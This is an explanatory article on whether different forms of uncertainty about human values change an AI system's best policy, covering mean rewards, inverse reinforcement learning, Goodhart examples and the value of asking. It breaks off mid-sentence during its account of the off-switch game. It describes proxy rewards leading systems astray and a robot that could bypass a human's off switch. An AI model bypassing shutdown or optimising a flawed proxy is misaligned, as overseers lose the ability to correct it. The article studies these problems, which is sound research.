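# Do different degrees of uncertainty about human values call for different AI policies?

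## What does it mean for an AI system to be uncertain about what people want?

For most of the field's history, designers have told an AI system how to judge results by giving it a complete goal before it starts work, and the system has treated that goal as correct. Many researchers now doubt that anyone can write such a goal for the things people care about outside games and puzzles, and they propose that the system should be uncertain about its goal instead. This uncertainty can take several forms. The system may have a description of human wishes that is slightly wrong everywhere, or one that is probably right but, if not, badly wrong. It may assign probabilities to many descriptions, or have a list of them without probabilities. These differences only sometimes change what the system should do. Working out when they do requires a few terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning,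 the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from numerical rewards.

### Policies, rewards and regret

A policy is a rule that says what the system does in each situation, given what it has observed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as a function that takes every state of the world and every action so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A policy is therefore a complete plan that covers every contingency, so "Ask the owner, then go ahead if the answer is yes" is a single policy even though it involves two decisions.

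A reward function assigns each outcome a number that measures how good it is. When the system acts over many steps, each state has a reward, and the usual total is r(s₁) + γr(s₂) + γ²r(s₃) + …, where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the total. Chess is the standard example of a reward function that a person can write down. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost position and 0 to every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward of its own, because a player wants to keep her only as a means of winning.

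Since actions have uncertain results, the system needs a way to score a policy before it knows the outcome. The score is usually expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a chess policy that wins 70% of its games and loses the rest has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, humans supply a reward function and the machine looks for the policy with the highest expected value. A reward function that the system treats as certainly correct is a fixed specification, and a system with one can be uncertain about the world but not about its goal. According to Russell, AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be unsure of the current state of the world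 and the effects of their actions, but continued to assume that machines would know the objective perfectly.

Regret measures how much a policy loses against the best available one. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it relative to a particular reward function r:

regret of π under r = (highest value that any policy achieves under r) − (value of π under r)

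If the best chess policy has an expected value of 0.9 and the system's policy has 0.4, the regret is 0.5. Regret is never negative. It depends on r, so a system that doesn't know the true goal cannot compute its own regret, only what the regret would be under each goal it considers possible.

### The case against a fixed specification

Outside chess, rewards are hard to specify. Regan and Boutilier point out that people find it extremely hard to quantify the strength of their preferences, and that a reward function needs such a number for every state and action. People also confuse the value of a state itself with the value of what it leads to, and only the first belongs in the reward function.

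That last mistake can be disastrous, even though it sounds minor. Van Roy gives a small example with three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a final state with a large reward M. The system has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the final one, and then faces a long wait in the ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the designer scores the intermediate state M/20 instead of −1 because it leads to something good. If the wait is long enough and M is large enough, the best policy under the mistaken reward function is to enter the intermediate state and stay there forever. The system then receives M/20 per step by the designer's scores, but its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world.

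Learning the reward function from people does not remove the problem. Van Roy cites an experiment in which researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of clips from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting policy climbed the ladder that leads to a key and stalled at the top, presumably because people had favoured clips that showed progress towards the key.

Russell's alternative, set out in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), rests on three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, restate as their starting point. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. And the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which Russell takes broadly enough to include commands, permissions,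 inaction and the things people have built. The formal model that goes with the principles is the assistance game, in which a human knows the goal and a machine that shares the goal must learn it while acting. In Russell's account a fixed specification survives as an extreme special case, suitable where people can state the relevant objectives completely and correctly. Recommending a medical treatment is not such a case, since the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurer are not known at the start. (Benavoli and colleagues take the principles as a utilitarian premise and say that they do not necessarily endorse it.)

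Van Roy makes the same point with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. A genie aware that it might have misunderstood the king could have first asked whether he meant to include his food.

### Forms of uncertainty

Russell's second principle requires the machine to be uncertain but doesn't specify what that uncertainty consists of. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, a robot proposes risotto recipes to a human whose taste depends on the amount of butter, on a scale from 1 to 9. The figures below are invented to illustrate how many different things "the robot isn't sure what she likes" can mean.

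| What the robot has | What it comes to for the risotto |
|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Her score for 6 units of butter is 8, and the scores for all other amounts are exact too |
| Approximate specification (nearly right) | Every score on the robot's list lies within ε = 0.5 of her own |
| High-probability specification (probably right) | The list is correct except with probability δ = 0.05, and in that case it may be wrong by any amount |
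| Probability distribution over candidate goals | There is a 70% chance that she likes risotto rich and a 30% chance that she likes it light |
| Bare set of candidate goals | She likes it rich or she likes it light, and the robot has no probability for either |
| Incomplete preferences | She ranks many recipes, but she neither prefers the tastier one to the healthier one, nor the reverse, nor finds them equally good |

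*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gives exact definitions of "nearly right" and "probably right" for an AI agent that makes public decisions, such as setting tax rates. It measures success by the population's expected welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. A policy is approximately aligned if, from every state of society, its expected welfare is at most ε below the best policy's. It is probably approximately aligned if, for any given state, that bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The two tolerances aren't interchangeable, because ε is an amount of welfare and δ is a probability. Both definitions apply to the policy, not to the description of the goal, and a nearly right description doesn't guarantee a nearly right policy. In Van Roy's three-state world, the designer misjudges one state by a small fraction of the prize, and the resulting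 policy is as bad as a policy can be.

*Probabilities over goals.* The usual way to get a distribution over candidate goals is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, starts from behaviour and works back to the reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the system begins with a prior p(r), the probability it gives to each reward function before seeing any data. It also needs a model of how a person with reward function r would behave, which yields p(D | r), the probability of the observed behaviour D. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated probabilities:

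p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

The result depends on both ingredients. Suppose a good cook burns the rice by accident. Under a model in which people always do what is best for them, this is evidence that the cook wanted burnt rice. Russell makes the same point about chess, where a machine that assumed perfect rationality could conclude that the losing player preferred to lose.

*A bare set.* Some researchers would rather not commit to a model of that kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations from several imperfect people and sets an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. The method keeps every reward function that respects all of these limits, without treating any as more probable than another. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set never grows and may shrink.

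This avoids the probabilistic model but assumes instead that the declared limits are true. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, the procedure can rule out the true goal. The remaining set may also contain useless reward functions. For example, one that gives every action in every state the same score is compatible with any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore need further rules for choosing a reward function from the set before a system can act on it.

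*Incomplete preferences.* All the forms so far are compatible with there being one correct ranking of outcomes that the system has failed to identify. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a person who declines to choose may instead be torn between aims that cannot be traded off against each other. This is different from being indifferent or having a preference that the machine has yet to discover. Eckersley considers building this into an objective either as a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unordered or as a degree of confidence in each comparison, such as being 70% sure that one outcome is better.

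### How much uncertainty, and whose

The amount of uncertainty can vary greatly within each form in the table, so the forms can't be ranked from less uncertain to more. A robot that gives "she likes it rich" a probability of 0.99 is much less uncertain than one that gives it 0.5, though both have a distribution over the same two goals. The robot with a bare set has the same two goals but no probabilities for them. Reading its uncertainty as fifty-fifty would add a claim that the set doesn't support, because those probabilities fix the odds at which the robot should gamble on cream.

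More data reduces uncertainty but doesn't necessarily change its form. Kim and colleagues' set of reward functions shrinks as demonstrators are added, but it remains a set. Turning it into a distribution would require a prior and a model of behaviour, which no number of demonstrations supplies. Some uncertainty also remains however much data there is. In the risotto example, Benavoli and colleagues have the robot learn from 8 of the human's pairwise choices, and then from 30. After 30, the robot's average estimate ranks the recipes as she does, but the estimated curve still differs from hers. More choices need not make it match, because they reveal which of two recipes she prefers but not by how much.

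A probability over human preferences can express either the machine's uncertainty or the designer's, and the difference is easy to overlook because the formulas look the same. Marklund and colleagues observe that researchers commonly treat the prior over reward functions as the machine's own belief. They argue that such a prior is a component the designer has chosen and installed, so it is part of what needs judging and it makes little sense to judge a policy by it. For example, a machine that starts out 99% sure of the wrong goal will rate its own policy very highly. They therefore use the probabilities to represent the designer's doubt, including the doubt of a designer who has not had time to spell out their own preferences.

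A machine can also be ignorant of the true goal without taking its ignorance into account. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers model the true reward function as random because the machine does not know it. The function is too complex for anyone to codify exactly, so the machine optimises an approximation, called a proxy, as its goal. Designers must decide separately whether to make the machine account for its uncertainty, which is worth doing only if it changes what the machine does.

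### Is uncertainty about the goal different from looking for the right one?

Researchers have not always agreed on whether the plan is to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find a single true utility function (here, another name for the reward function). In 2019 Michael Cohen posted a short proposal, "IRL in General Environments", on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research. He complained that people tend to describe IRL as though it were nearly complete. Rohin Shah, then at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, replied that nobody who had spent much time there believed one could simply run IRL and obtain the one true utility function. When another participant quoted Russell to suggest that this did sound like the plan, Shah agreed that it sounded similar but added that uncertainty over rewards was central to Russell's story, "which is a bit different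 from getting a single true utility function".

Cohen could not see the difference, because in Cohen's view being uncertain about a utility function means believing that a correct one exists and continuing to update the probabilities of what it might be. Shah replied that the intended contrast was between acting while uncertain and acting on a utility function that the system takes as known. Cohen had also noted that the evidence may never single out one utility function, so even a system with unlimited data would stay uncertain. Shah agreed, but asked why that mattered if the system could be sure of the right policy without being sure of the utility function behind it. Cohen then said that perhaps they did not disagree on anything.

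Cohen and Shah were mostly describing different things. Cohen's account is about what the system believes. It seems exactly right for a probability distribution over candidate goals, since one candidate is supposed to be true, but it fits incomplete preferences badly, because there may be no complete ranking to find. Shah's question is about what the system does. It is a good question to ask, because the risotto robot can serve the best recipe without ever learning the human's exact scores. Regan and Boutilier found that very imprecise reward functions were often enough to find good or even optimal policies, provided that the questions to the user focused on what mattered.

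Still, it is harder to be certain about the policy than Shah's question suggests. Reward functions that all recommend the same behaviour in the situations observed so far may recommend different behaviour in a new one, and then it matters which of them is right. Choices under risk also depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which the risotto choices didn't show. Acting under uncertainty is sometimes the same as acting on a known goal, since Russell grants that uncertainty which no further evidence can resolve averages out into a single definite objective.

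A small decision problem is enough to test these claims. A system must choose between two actions, and it considers two goals possible. For example, action A could be cooking a new recipe that the human will either love or find inedible, and action B could be cooking the usual one.

| | Goal 1 (probability p) | Goal 2 (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −8 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 |

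Before it acts, the system may also ask the human which goal is right. Asking subtracts 1 from the reward for the action it then chooses.

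## When does uncertainty leave the best policy unchanged?

Suppose the system has nobody to ask. It must choose between the new recipe (A) and the usual one (B) based only on p, the probability that Goal 1 is the true goal. The new recipe is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8 on average, and the usual one is worth 3 under either goal. At p = 0.7, the new recipe is worth 4.6 on average, so the system should cook it.

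Now take a second system that is certain about the goal, because its designer has told it that the new recipe is worth exactly 4.6 and the usual one exactly 3. It cooks the new recipe too. As long as neither system can learn anything about the goal, nobody could tell from their choices which one is uncertain. This holds for other numbers too, and it is the main reason to doubt that uncertainty about the goal will by itself change how an AI system behaves.

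### The mean reward

Let the candidate goals be r₁, …, rₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let P(o | π) be the probability that policy π leads to outcome o. The value of π, averaged over the candidate goals, is

Σᵢ pᵢ Σₒ P(o | π) rᵢ(o) = Σₒ P(o | π) Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(o)

The last part of the right-hand side, Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(o), is the mean reward of outcome o. The two sides differ only in the order of addition. The order can change because P(o | π) does not depend on i, meaning that the policy leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities whichever goal is true. So every policy has the same score under the uncertain system's calculation as under the mean reward, and the same policy scores highest under both.

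Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for systems that act over many steps. In their four-state example, at least three quite different reward functions explain the expert's behavior. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gives the system a probability distribution over such functions, and they needed a rule for choosing actions from that distribution.

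Their proof starts from a fixed policy and a fixed starting state. The policy has an expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted, and these numbers are the same whatever the rewards are. Written as a list of weights w, they give the policy's value as the weighted sum w · R, where R lists the rewards of the states. Averaging over the candidate goals then gives

E[w · R] = w · E[R]

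and E[R] is the mean reward. Suppose that a cleaning robot's policy gives the kitchen a weight of 6 and the hall a weight of 4. Under one candidate goal the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0, which makes the policy worth 6. Under the other the kitchen is worth 0 and the hall 2, which makes it worth 8. If the two goals are equally probable, the average is 7. The mean reward is 0.5 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, and 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 is also 7.

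Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly than their proof supports. They measure how far a policy falls short in each starting state, combine the shortfalls into one number, and claim that the best policy for the mean reward minimises the expected result under any of a whole family of combining formulas. The claim holds for plain addition but can fail for the square root of the sum of squares, which counts two shortfalls of 1 under the same goal as 1.41 instead of 2. With that formula, the expected result depends on whether a policy's shortfalls occur under the same goal or under different ones, which can't be determined from the mean reward. The result for expected value in each state, which is the one that matters here, is sound.

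The distribution is still useful because the system needs it to work out the mean. On randomly generated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method lost substantially less reward than an earlier algorithm, which in one special case amounts to picking the single most probable reward function. Once the system has the mean, it can discard the rest of the distribution if it is not going to learn any more.

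*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the assistance game, extends the same theorem. In one version of the game, the human and the robot take turns during a learning phase, and then the robot works alone. In this second phase, the robot's best policy is the best policy for the mean of its beliefs. So even in an assistance game, once the learning is over, uncertainty affects the best policy only through that mean.

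A system can also learn the mean reward without anyone writing down a distribution over rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of human behaviour paired with known rewards, and penalise it by the square of its error. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so with enough data the network's output for a new person approaches the mean reward given that person's behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that in the limit no method can do better on average. The trained network outputs only one number per state, but those numbers are the right response to uncertainty about the reward.

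### What the result assumes

Two assumptions concern how the system values outcomes. The candidate goals must share a scale, so that a score of 10 under Goal 1 is as good as a score of 10 under Goal 2. Otherwise, averaging the scores is meaningless. The system must also be risk-neutral, which *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025) describes as ignoring the spread of results and taking the action with the highest mean.

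The third assumption is that nothing the system can observe is evidence about which goal is true. If the human can answer a question, the policy "ask, then cook what she wants" leads to the new recipe when Goal 1 is true and to the usual one when Goal 2 is true. The probability of an outcome then depends on the goal, so the order of the sums can no longer be swapped.

This assumption is easy to break without noticing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives an example in which the designer gives the system a proxy reward function before the system learns about its environment. Much of the analysis concerns "coherent" proxies, which equal the average of the true reward given the proxy. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises such a mean reward does worse than one that picks a policy blindly, unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information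 about the true goal.

Maximising the mean reward can do worse than choosing blindly because the mean is out of date, even though the best policy for the mean should do at least as well. In the paper's simplest model, a policy chosen blindly is more likely to lead to a safe outcome (say 90%) than an outcome chosen blindly is to be safe (say 1%). An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does no harm, while most conceivable rearrangements of the world would be terrible. A system that discovers where a blindly chosen policy leads has therefore learned that this outcome is probably safe. If it keeps maximising the old average, it ignores that evidence about the goal. One remedy the paper proposes is for the system to learn what the designer wants directly from the environment.

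Michael Cohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, another short post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a general argument from the same assumption. According to Cohen, however uncertain a system is about its utility function, if it doesn't expect any future observation to change its probabilities, it will act as though its utility function were the weighted mixture of all the candidates. Cohen was responding to the common intuition that a system unsure of its utility function will act more conservatively until it knows more. He suggested that people who feel uncertainty is central to a safety proposal should think about expected information gain instead.

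The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the system is sure and, with two candidate goals, reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Expected information gain is the average distance between the system's present probabilities and those it will have m steps later:

expected gain = E[ KL( beliefs at time t + m ‖ beliefs at time t ) ]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. Suppose two kitchen robots both have p = 0.5. The first expects the human to come in and say which goal is right, so its expected information gain is one bit. The second works alone and will never find out, so its expected gain is zero. Although the robots are equally uncertain, only the second is bound to behave like a system with a fixed specification.

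Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, agreed that a distribution over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain. Shah had kept talking about uncertainty because that is what changes in the code. The two agreed less about how long the difference lasts. Cohen had written that the expected gain falls to zero "pretty fast", and Shah pointed out that the theorem Cohen cited says only that it does so eventually. Cohen answered that the total gain over all time is finite, so the gain at time t would shrink faster than 1/t. That rate doesn't quite follow from a finite total, which is also compatible with bursts of learning that grow rarer and rarer.

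Cohen's replacement is an improvement, but information gain isn't quite the right quantity either, because information is only valuable if it could change the decision. If the new recipe in the example were instead worth 10 under Goal 1 and 4 under Goal 2, with the usual one still worth 3, the system should cook the new recipe whichever goal is true, even if it expects to gain a full bit by finding out which one is.

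### Thresholds

In the original example, the system cooks the new recipe if 18p − 8 is more than 3, which happens when p is above 11/18, or about 0.61. A change in its uncertainty affects the choice only if it moves p across that threshold. The system cooks the new recipe whether it is 62% or 99% sure of Goal 1, and the usual one whether it is 60% sure of Goal 1 or certain of Goal 2.

Entropy is a poor guide to behaviour for the same reason. It is 0.88 bits at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, but the choices differ. It falls from 1 bit at p = 0.5 to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1, yet the choice stays the same.

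More options mean more thresholds. Suppose the system can also cook a milder version of the new recipe, action C, which is worth 7 under Goal 1 and 1 under Goal 2, or 6p + 1 on average.

| Probability of Goal 1 | A: new recipe | B: usual recipe | C: milder version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.4 | 3 | 2.2 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | C |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 3 | 5.2 | C |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 3 | 6.4 | A |

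The thresholds now lie at 1/3 and 3/4. Between them the best choice is the milder version, although a system sure of Goal 1 would cook A and a system sure of Goal 2 would cook B. So uncertainty can change behaviour even without learning, because an uncertain system can hedge by choosing something that no system certain of one goal would choose. But a designer could get the same hedging from a fixed specification that assigns 1 to A, 3 to B and 4 to C.

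### A robot that goes left

*When Goodharting is optimal*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, examines an unpleasant side of this result. A robot stands in a row of three squares and can move one square per turn or stay put. One candidate goal gives a reward of 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives the same reward for every turn on the right square. The robot considers the first goal 50.1% probable and the second 49.9%, and it will never learn more. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there.

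A difference of 0.2 percentage points has eliminated one of the two goals. Armstrong argues that the policy is still the right one, although to many people this looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that even a person who cares only about the right-hand square should have accepted the policy beforehand.

If this person doesn't yet know which goal the robot will find more probable, and regards both cases as equally likely, a robot that always serves the more probable goal gives them an even chance of getting 1 per turn, for an expected 0.5. A "fair" robot that shuttles between the ends spends half its time crossing the centre and is on the right-hand square only one turn in four, so it gives the person 0.25. Longer stays at each end bring that figure closer to 0.5 but never reach it. The person will object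 on learning that their goal is the less probable one, but so does anyone who accepts a fair bet and loses. By the same reasoning, a robot that tossed a coin and then served one goal forever would have been just as acceptable in advance.

The argument is correct, but few people would want a powerful system to treat their values this way. Armstrong attributes this reluctance to things people know about their values that the example leaves out.

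### When the one-sided policy is a mistake

In the robot's world, maximising the mean reward and maximising the reward under the most probable goal give the same policy, because the two goals never reward the same square and are equally easy to satisfy. In the kitchen, the two procedures can disagree. At p = 0.6, Goal 1 is more probable, and the new recipe is best under it, but the new recipe's mean reward is 2.8, less than the usual recipe's 3. A system that follows only the most probable goal ignores how bad the result would be if that goal were wrong. Armstrong's first condition is therefore that the system should average the reward across goals.

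How well averaging over possible goals works depends on the probabilities assigned to them. Armstrong worries most about cases in which the true goal has too little probability or is missing from the list, and this seems the hardest problem to fix. Human values are probably complicated, and learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, so a crude proxy for those values may start with a much higher probability than the true goal. The person who cared about the right-hand square accepted the robot's policy because the true goal was as likely as not to come out ahead. Someone who knows that the true goal usually comes out behind has no reason to accept the policy. If the true goal is missing from the list, evidence can't correct the mistake, because under Bayes' theorem a probability of zero stays at zero.

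Armstrong has also shown how a designer might use such a suspicion. In a nail factory, the owner might want usable nails while the system has only a proxy, the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. With invented figures for illustration, ordinary production yields 100 pieces, 90 of them nails, and all-out production yields 1,000 pieces, 10 of them nails. If the system has no information about how the proxy errs, it may assign equal probability to equal errors in opposite directions. It must then give weight to both the owner's real goal and a mirror-image goal, equal to twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails.

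| | Ordinary production | All-out production |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's goal (nails) | 90 | 10 |
| Mirror-image goal | 110 | 1,990 |
| Mean of the two (pieces of metal) | 100 | 1,000 |

The errors cancel out and the mean is just the proxy, so the system maximises the proxy. But nobody who runs a nail factory has the mirror-image goal. The designer may be able to rule it out by telling the system that maximising the proxy would be worse for the true goal than carrying on as usual. The mean of the remaining goals then favours ordinary production. Armstrong argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that anyone who expects a proxy to backfire already knows something special about the true goal. For some goals, a proxy does better than expected when strongly optimised. The distribution of the error matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value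 alignment* that Goodhart's law depends critically on how common very large discrepancies are.

In the factory example, one sentence of extra knowledge was enough because there were only two candidates. With realistic values, the designer would need to supply probabilities for a vast range of possible errors, and a designer who could do that well would be much of the way to stating the true goal.

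#### Unequal scales

If every number under Goal 2 is multiplied by 10, the new recipe is worth −80 and the usual one 30. Goal 2's ranking of the dishes, and even of gambles between them, stays the same. But the threshold rises from 0.61 to 0.94, because a mistake under Goal 2 now loses 110 instead of 11. A system with many candidate goals will tend to serve those that happen to assign large numbers to outcomes that are easy to achieve. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize.

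Armstrong's remedy is to put all the candidate goals on a common scale first, for example by giving the worst available option 0 and the best 1 under each goal. This stops any goal from winning just because its numbers are larger. Armstrong says that it removes the problem entirely and adds only small distortions, but the distortions needn't be small. On the common scale, the recipes are worth 1 and 0 under Goal 1 and 0 and 1 under Goal 2, and the threshold falls to 0.5. If the original numbers were comparable, rescaling has discarded the fact that an inedible dinner is a bigger loss than a missed treat. Whether there is a right way to compare the scales of different values is an old question in ethics, and the mean-reward result assumes an answer.

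#### Diminishing returns

The robot's goals are linear, meaning that the thousandth turn on a square counts as much as the first. Human values are rarely linear. In Armstrong's example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with the usual amounts of both.

A small calculation shows the effect. Give the robot ten turns to divide between left and right, ignore the time it takes to move, and let the left-hand goal have a probability of 0.6. With k turns on the left, the mean reward under linear goals is 0.6k + 0.4(10 − k). This rises with every turn spent on the left, so the best policy is to spend all ten there, for a total of 6. Now suppose that n turns on the right square are worth only √n under the goal in question, and likewise for the left. The mean reward becomes

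0.6√k + 0.4√(10 − k)

Ten turns on the left are now worth 1.90, and an even split is worth 2.24. The best division is seven turns on the left and three on the right, worth 2.28, so the robot serves both goals.

The best policy also depends more finely on the probabilities than before, with several thresholds that each shift a single turn. When the left-hand goal has a probability of 0.501, the best split is five turns on each side. At 0.8 it is nine on the left and one on the right, and at 0.9 the robot again spends every turn on the left. In Armstrong's own version, which has a milder curve and a discount for later turns, the robot returns to both squares infinitely often as long as neither goal has zero probability.

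It would be a mistake to read this as an exception to the mean-reward result. The formula above is a mean reward. A system that was certain that this formula was the true goal would also spend seven turns on the left and three on the right. Diminishing returns change the candidate goals and with them their average, and the system then maximises that average as before. (To fit Ramachandran and Amir's proof, where rewards depend only on the current state, the state has to include a count of the turns spent on each side.)

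A designer may not know how quickly returns diminish. One commenter on Armstrong's post noted that if the system averages over many possible curves, those that flatten slowest will probably dominate the average, because they reach the highest values at the extremes. Armstrong answered that the curves should be rescaled too, which brings back the difficulty about scales.

#### Gains from trade

A compromise can be the best choice even when returns don't diminish. Armstrong adds squares to the robot's world that earn reward under both goals. One of them gives 0.7 per turn under the left-hand goal and 0.5 under the right-hand goal. With the original probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, its mean reward is 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes to the compromise square and stays there. The left square has the higher mean reward only when the probability of the left-hand goal is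 above 0.625. The milder recipe in the kitchen example works the same way.

The reverse can also happen. If a square gives 1.5 under the left-hand goal and −0.1 under the right-hand goal, its mean reward is 0.70, and the robot picks it even though this harms the right-hand goal. The outcome depends on the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that cannot do better by one goal without doing worse by another. Where the boundary bulges outwards, there are good compromises, and the system needs strong beliefs before it goes to an extreme. Where it is flat, a tiny shift in probability can move the system from one extreme to the other. Armstrong expects this problem mainly from antagonistic goals, such as keeping people happy and minimising suffering whatever the consequences, and less from goals that only compete for resources.

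### Knowing the goal and knowing the policy

Uncertainty about the goal doesn't matter when one policy is best under every candidate goal, because that policy is also best under any weighted average of them. This result is much more robust than the general mean-reward result because it doesn't require a common scale for the goals or neutrality towards risk. It doesn't require probabilities either, so a system with only a set of candidate goals can act as confidently as one with a full probability distribution over them.

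In an exchange with Shah, Cohen reasoned that a system should understand the true utility function well by the time it stops learning, and wondered whether this meant being able to identify the best policy. Shah thought that even this asked too much, because a household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. That seems right for cleaning, but it depends on near misses doing little harm, and Van Roy's three-state world shows that this isn't always the case.

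*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows exactly what various kinds of data leave uncertain about a reward function. If a person always acts optimally, and shows every optimal action when there are several, their behaviour reveals the reward function up to changes that preserve the set of optimal policies. A system that only needs an optimal policy for the same task can therefore ignore the remaining uncertainty.

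The guarantee covers only the environment in which the person acted. Suppose a cook always shops at the nearest store, which is also the cheapest. The goals "save time" and "save money" fit the data equally well and lead to the same choice of store. Then a closer but more expensive store opens. The old observations still can't distinguish the two goals, but the goals now call for different policies, so a system that didn't need to know which goal was right must now choose based on how probable it considers each one.

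*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a test for whether this can happen. For each environment in some range, the system computes its best policy's regret, averaged over the remaining candidate goals. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means zero regret under every candidate with nonzero probability. If the average is zero in every environment in the range and the true goal is among the candidates, the policy for the mean reward is optimal for the true goal in all of them, and nothing more is worth learning. If the average is above zero in some environment, as it is in the new store, the remaining candidates disagree there about the best policy.

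Imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. Someone who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones shows how much each option matters, as well as which is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* shows that if the system knows how noisy the person is, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping, which adds reward for reaching a state and subtracts it on leaving, so that the changes cancel over time. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing their average. For example, if a delivery is late half of the time, a reward of 4 for being on time and 0 for being late is indistinguishable from a reward of 2 in either case. The difference matters once the system can pay for a more reliable courier.

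All of these results assume that the system knows how people's behaviour relates to their goals, and without that knowledge the ambiguity is much worse. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a reward function and a way of planning, and that a preference for simple explanations isn't generally enough to pick out the right one. For example, a person who pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like a person who has the opposite goal and gets everything perfectly wrong. Observing behaviour can't distinguish the two, and they don't share a best policy, because whatever is best under one goal is worst under the other. If the system gives them equal probability, the mean reward is zero for every outcome, so it has no reason to prefer any policy. If it gives one goal slightly more probability, it pursues that goal wholeheartedly.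 When the data can't change the probabilities, which goal it pursues depends entirely on the prior that the designer chose.

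## How does the chance to learn what people want change the policy?

The mean-reward result stops applying once the kitchen robot can ask the human which goal is right. Asking reduces its reward by 1. If the answer is Goal 1, the robot cooks the new recipe and gets 10 − 1 = 9. If the answer is Goal 2, it cooks the usual one and gets 3 − 1 = 2. Asking first therefore yields 9p + 2(1 − p) = 7p + 2 on average, compared with 18p − 8 for cooking the new recipe straight away and 3 for cooking the usual one.

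| Probability of Goal 1 | New recipe | Usual recipe | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.2 | 3 | 2.7 | Usual recipe |
| 0.3 | −2.6 | 3 | 4.1 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 3 | 6.9 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 3 | 8.65 | New recipe |

Asking beats the usual recipe when p is above 1/7 and beats the new recipe when p is below 10/11. Between those two values, the robot asks, which no robot with a fixed specification for dishes would do. A robot that is certain the new recipe is worth 4.6 would lose 1 by asking and learn nothing it could use. Below 1/7 and above 10/11, the uncertain robot and the certain one behave alike.

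The value of information is how much better the robot expects to do if it learns the answer before it cooks, ignoring any loss from asking. When p is below 11/18, the robot would otherwise cook the usual recipe, so the answer helps only if Goal 1 is right, and then it adds 7. When p is above 11/18, the answer helps only if Goal 2 is right, and then it prevents a loss of 11. The value of information is therefore the smaller of 7p and 11(1 − p). It peaks at about 4.3, where the two dishes tie, so if asking lowered the payoff by 5, it would never be worthwhile, however unsure the robot was.

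The answer also has to be reliable. At p = 0.7, if the human gives the wrong answer more than about 28% of the time, the robot does better by cooking the new recipe without asking.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same reasoning to a robot that a human may want to turn off. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U], the average of U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her decision. If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth

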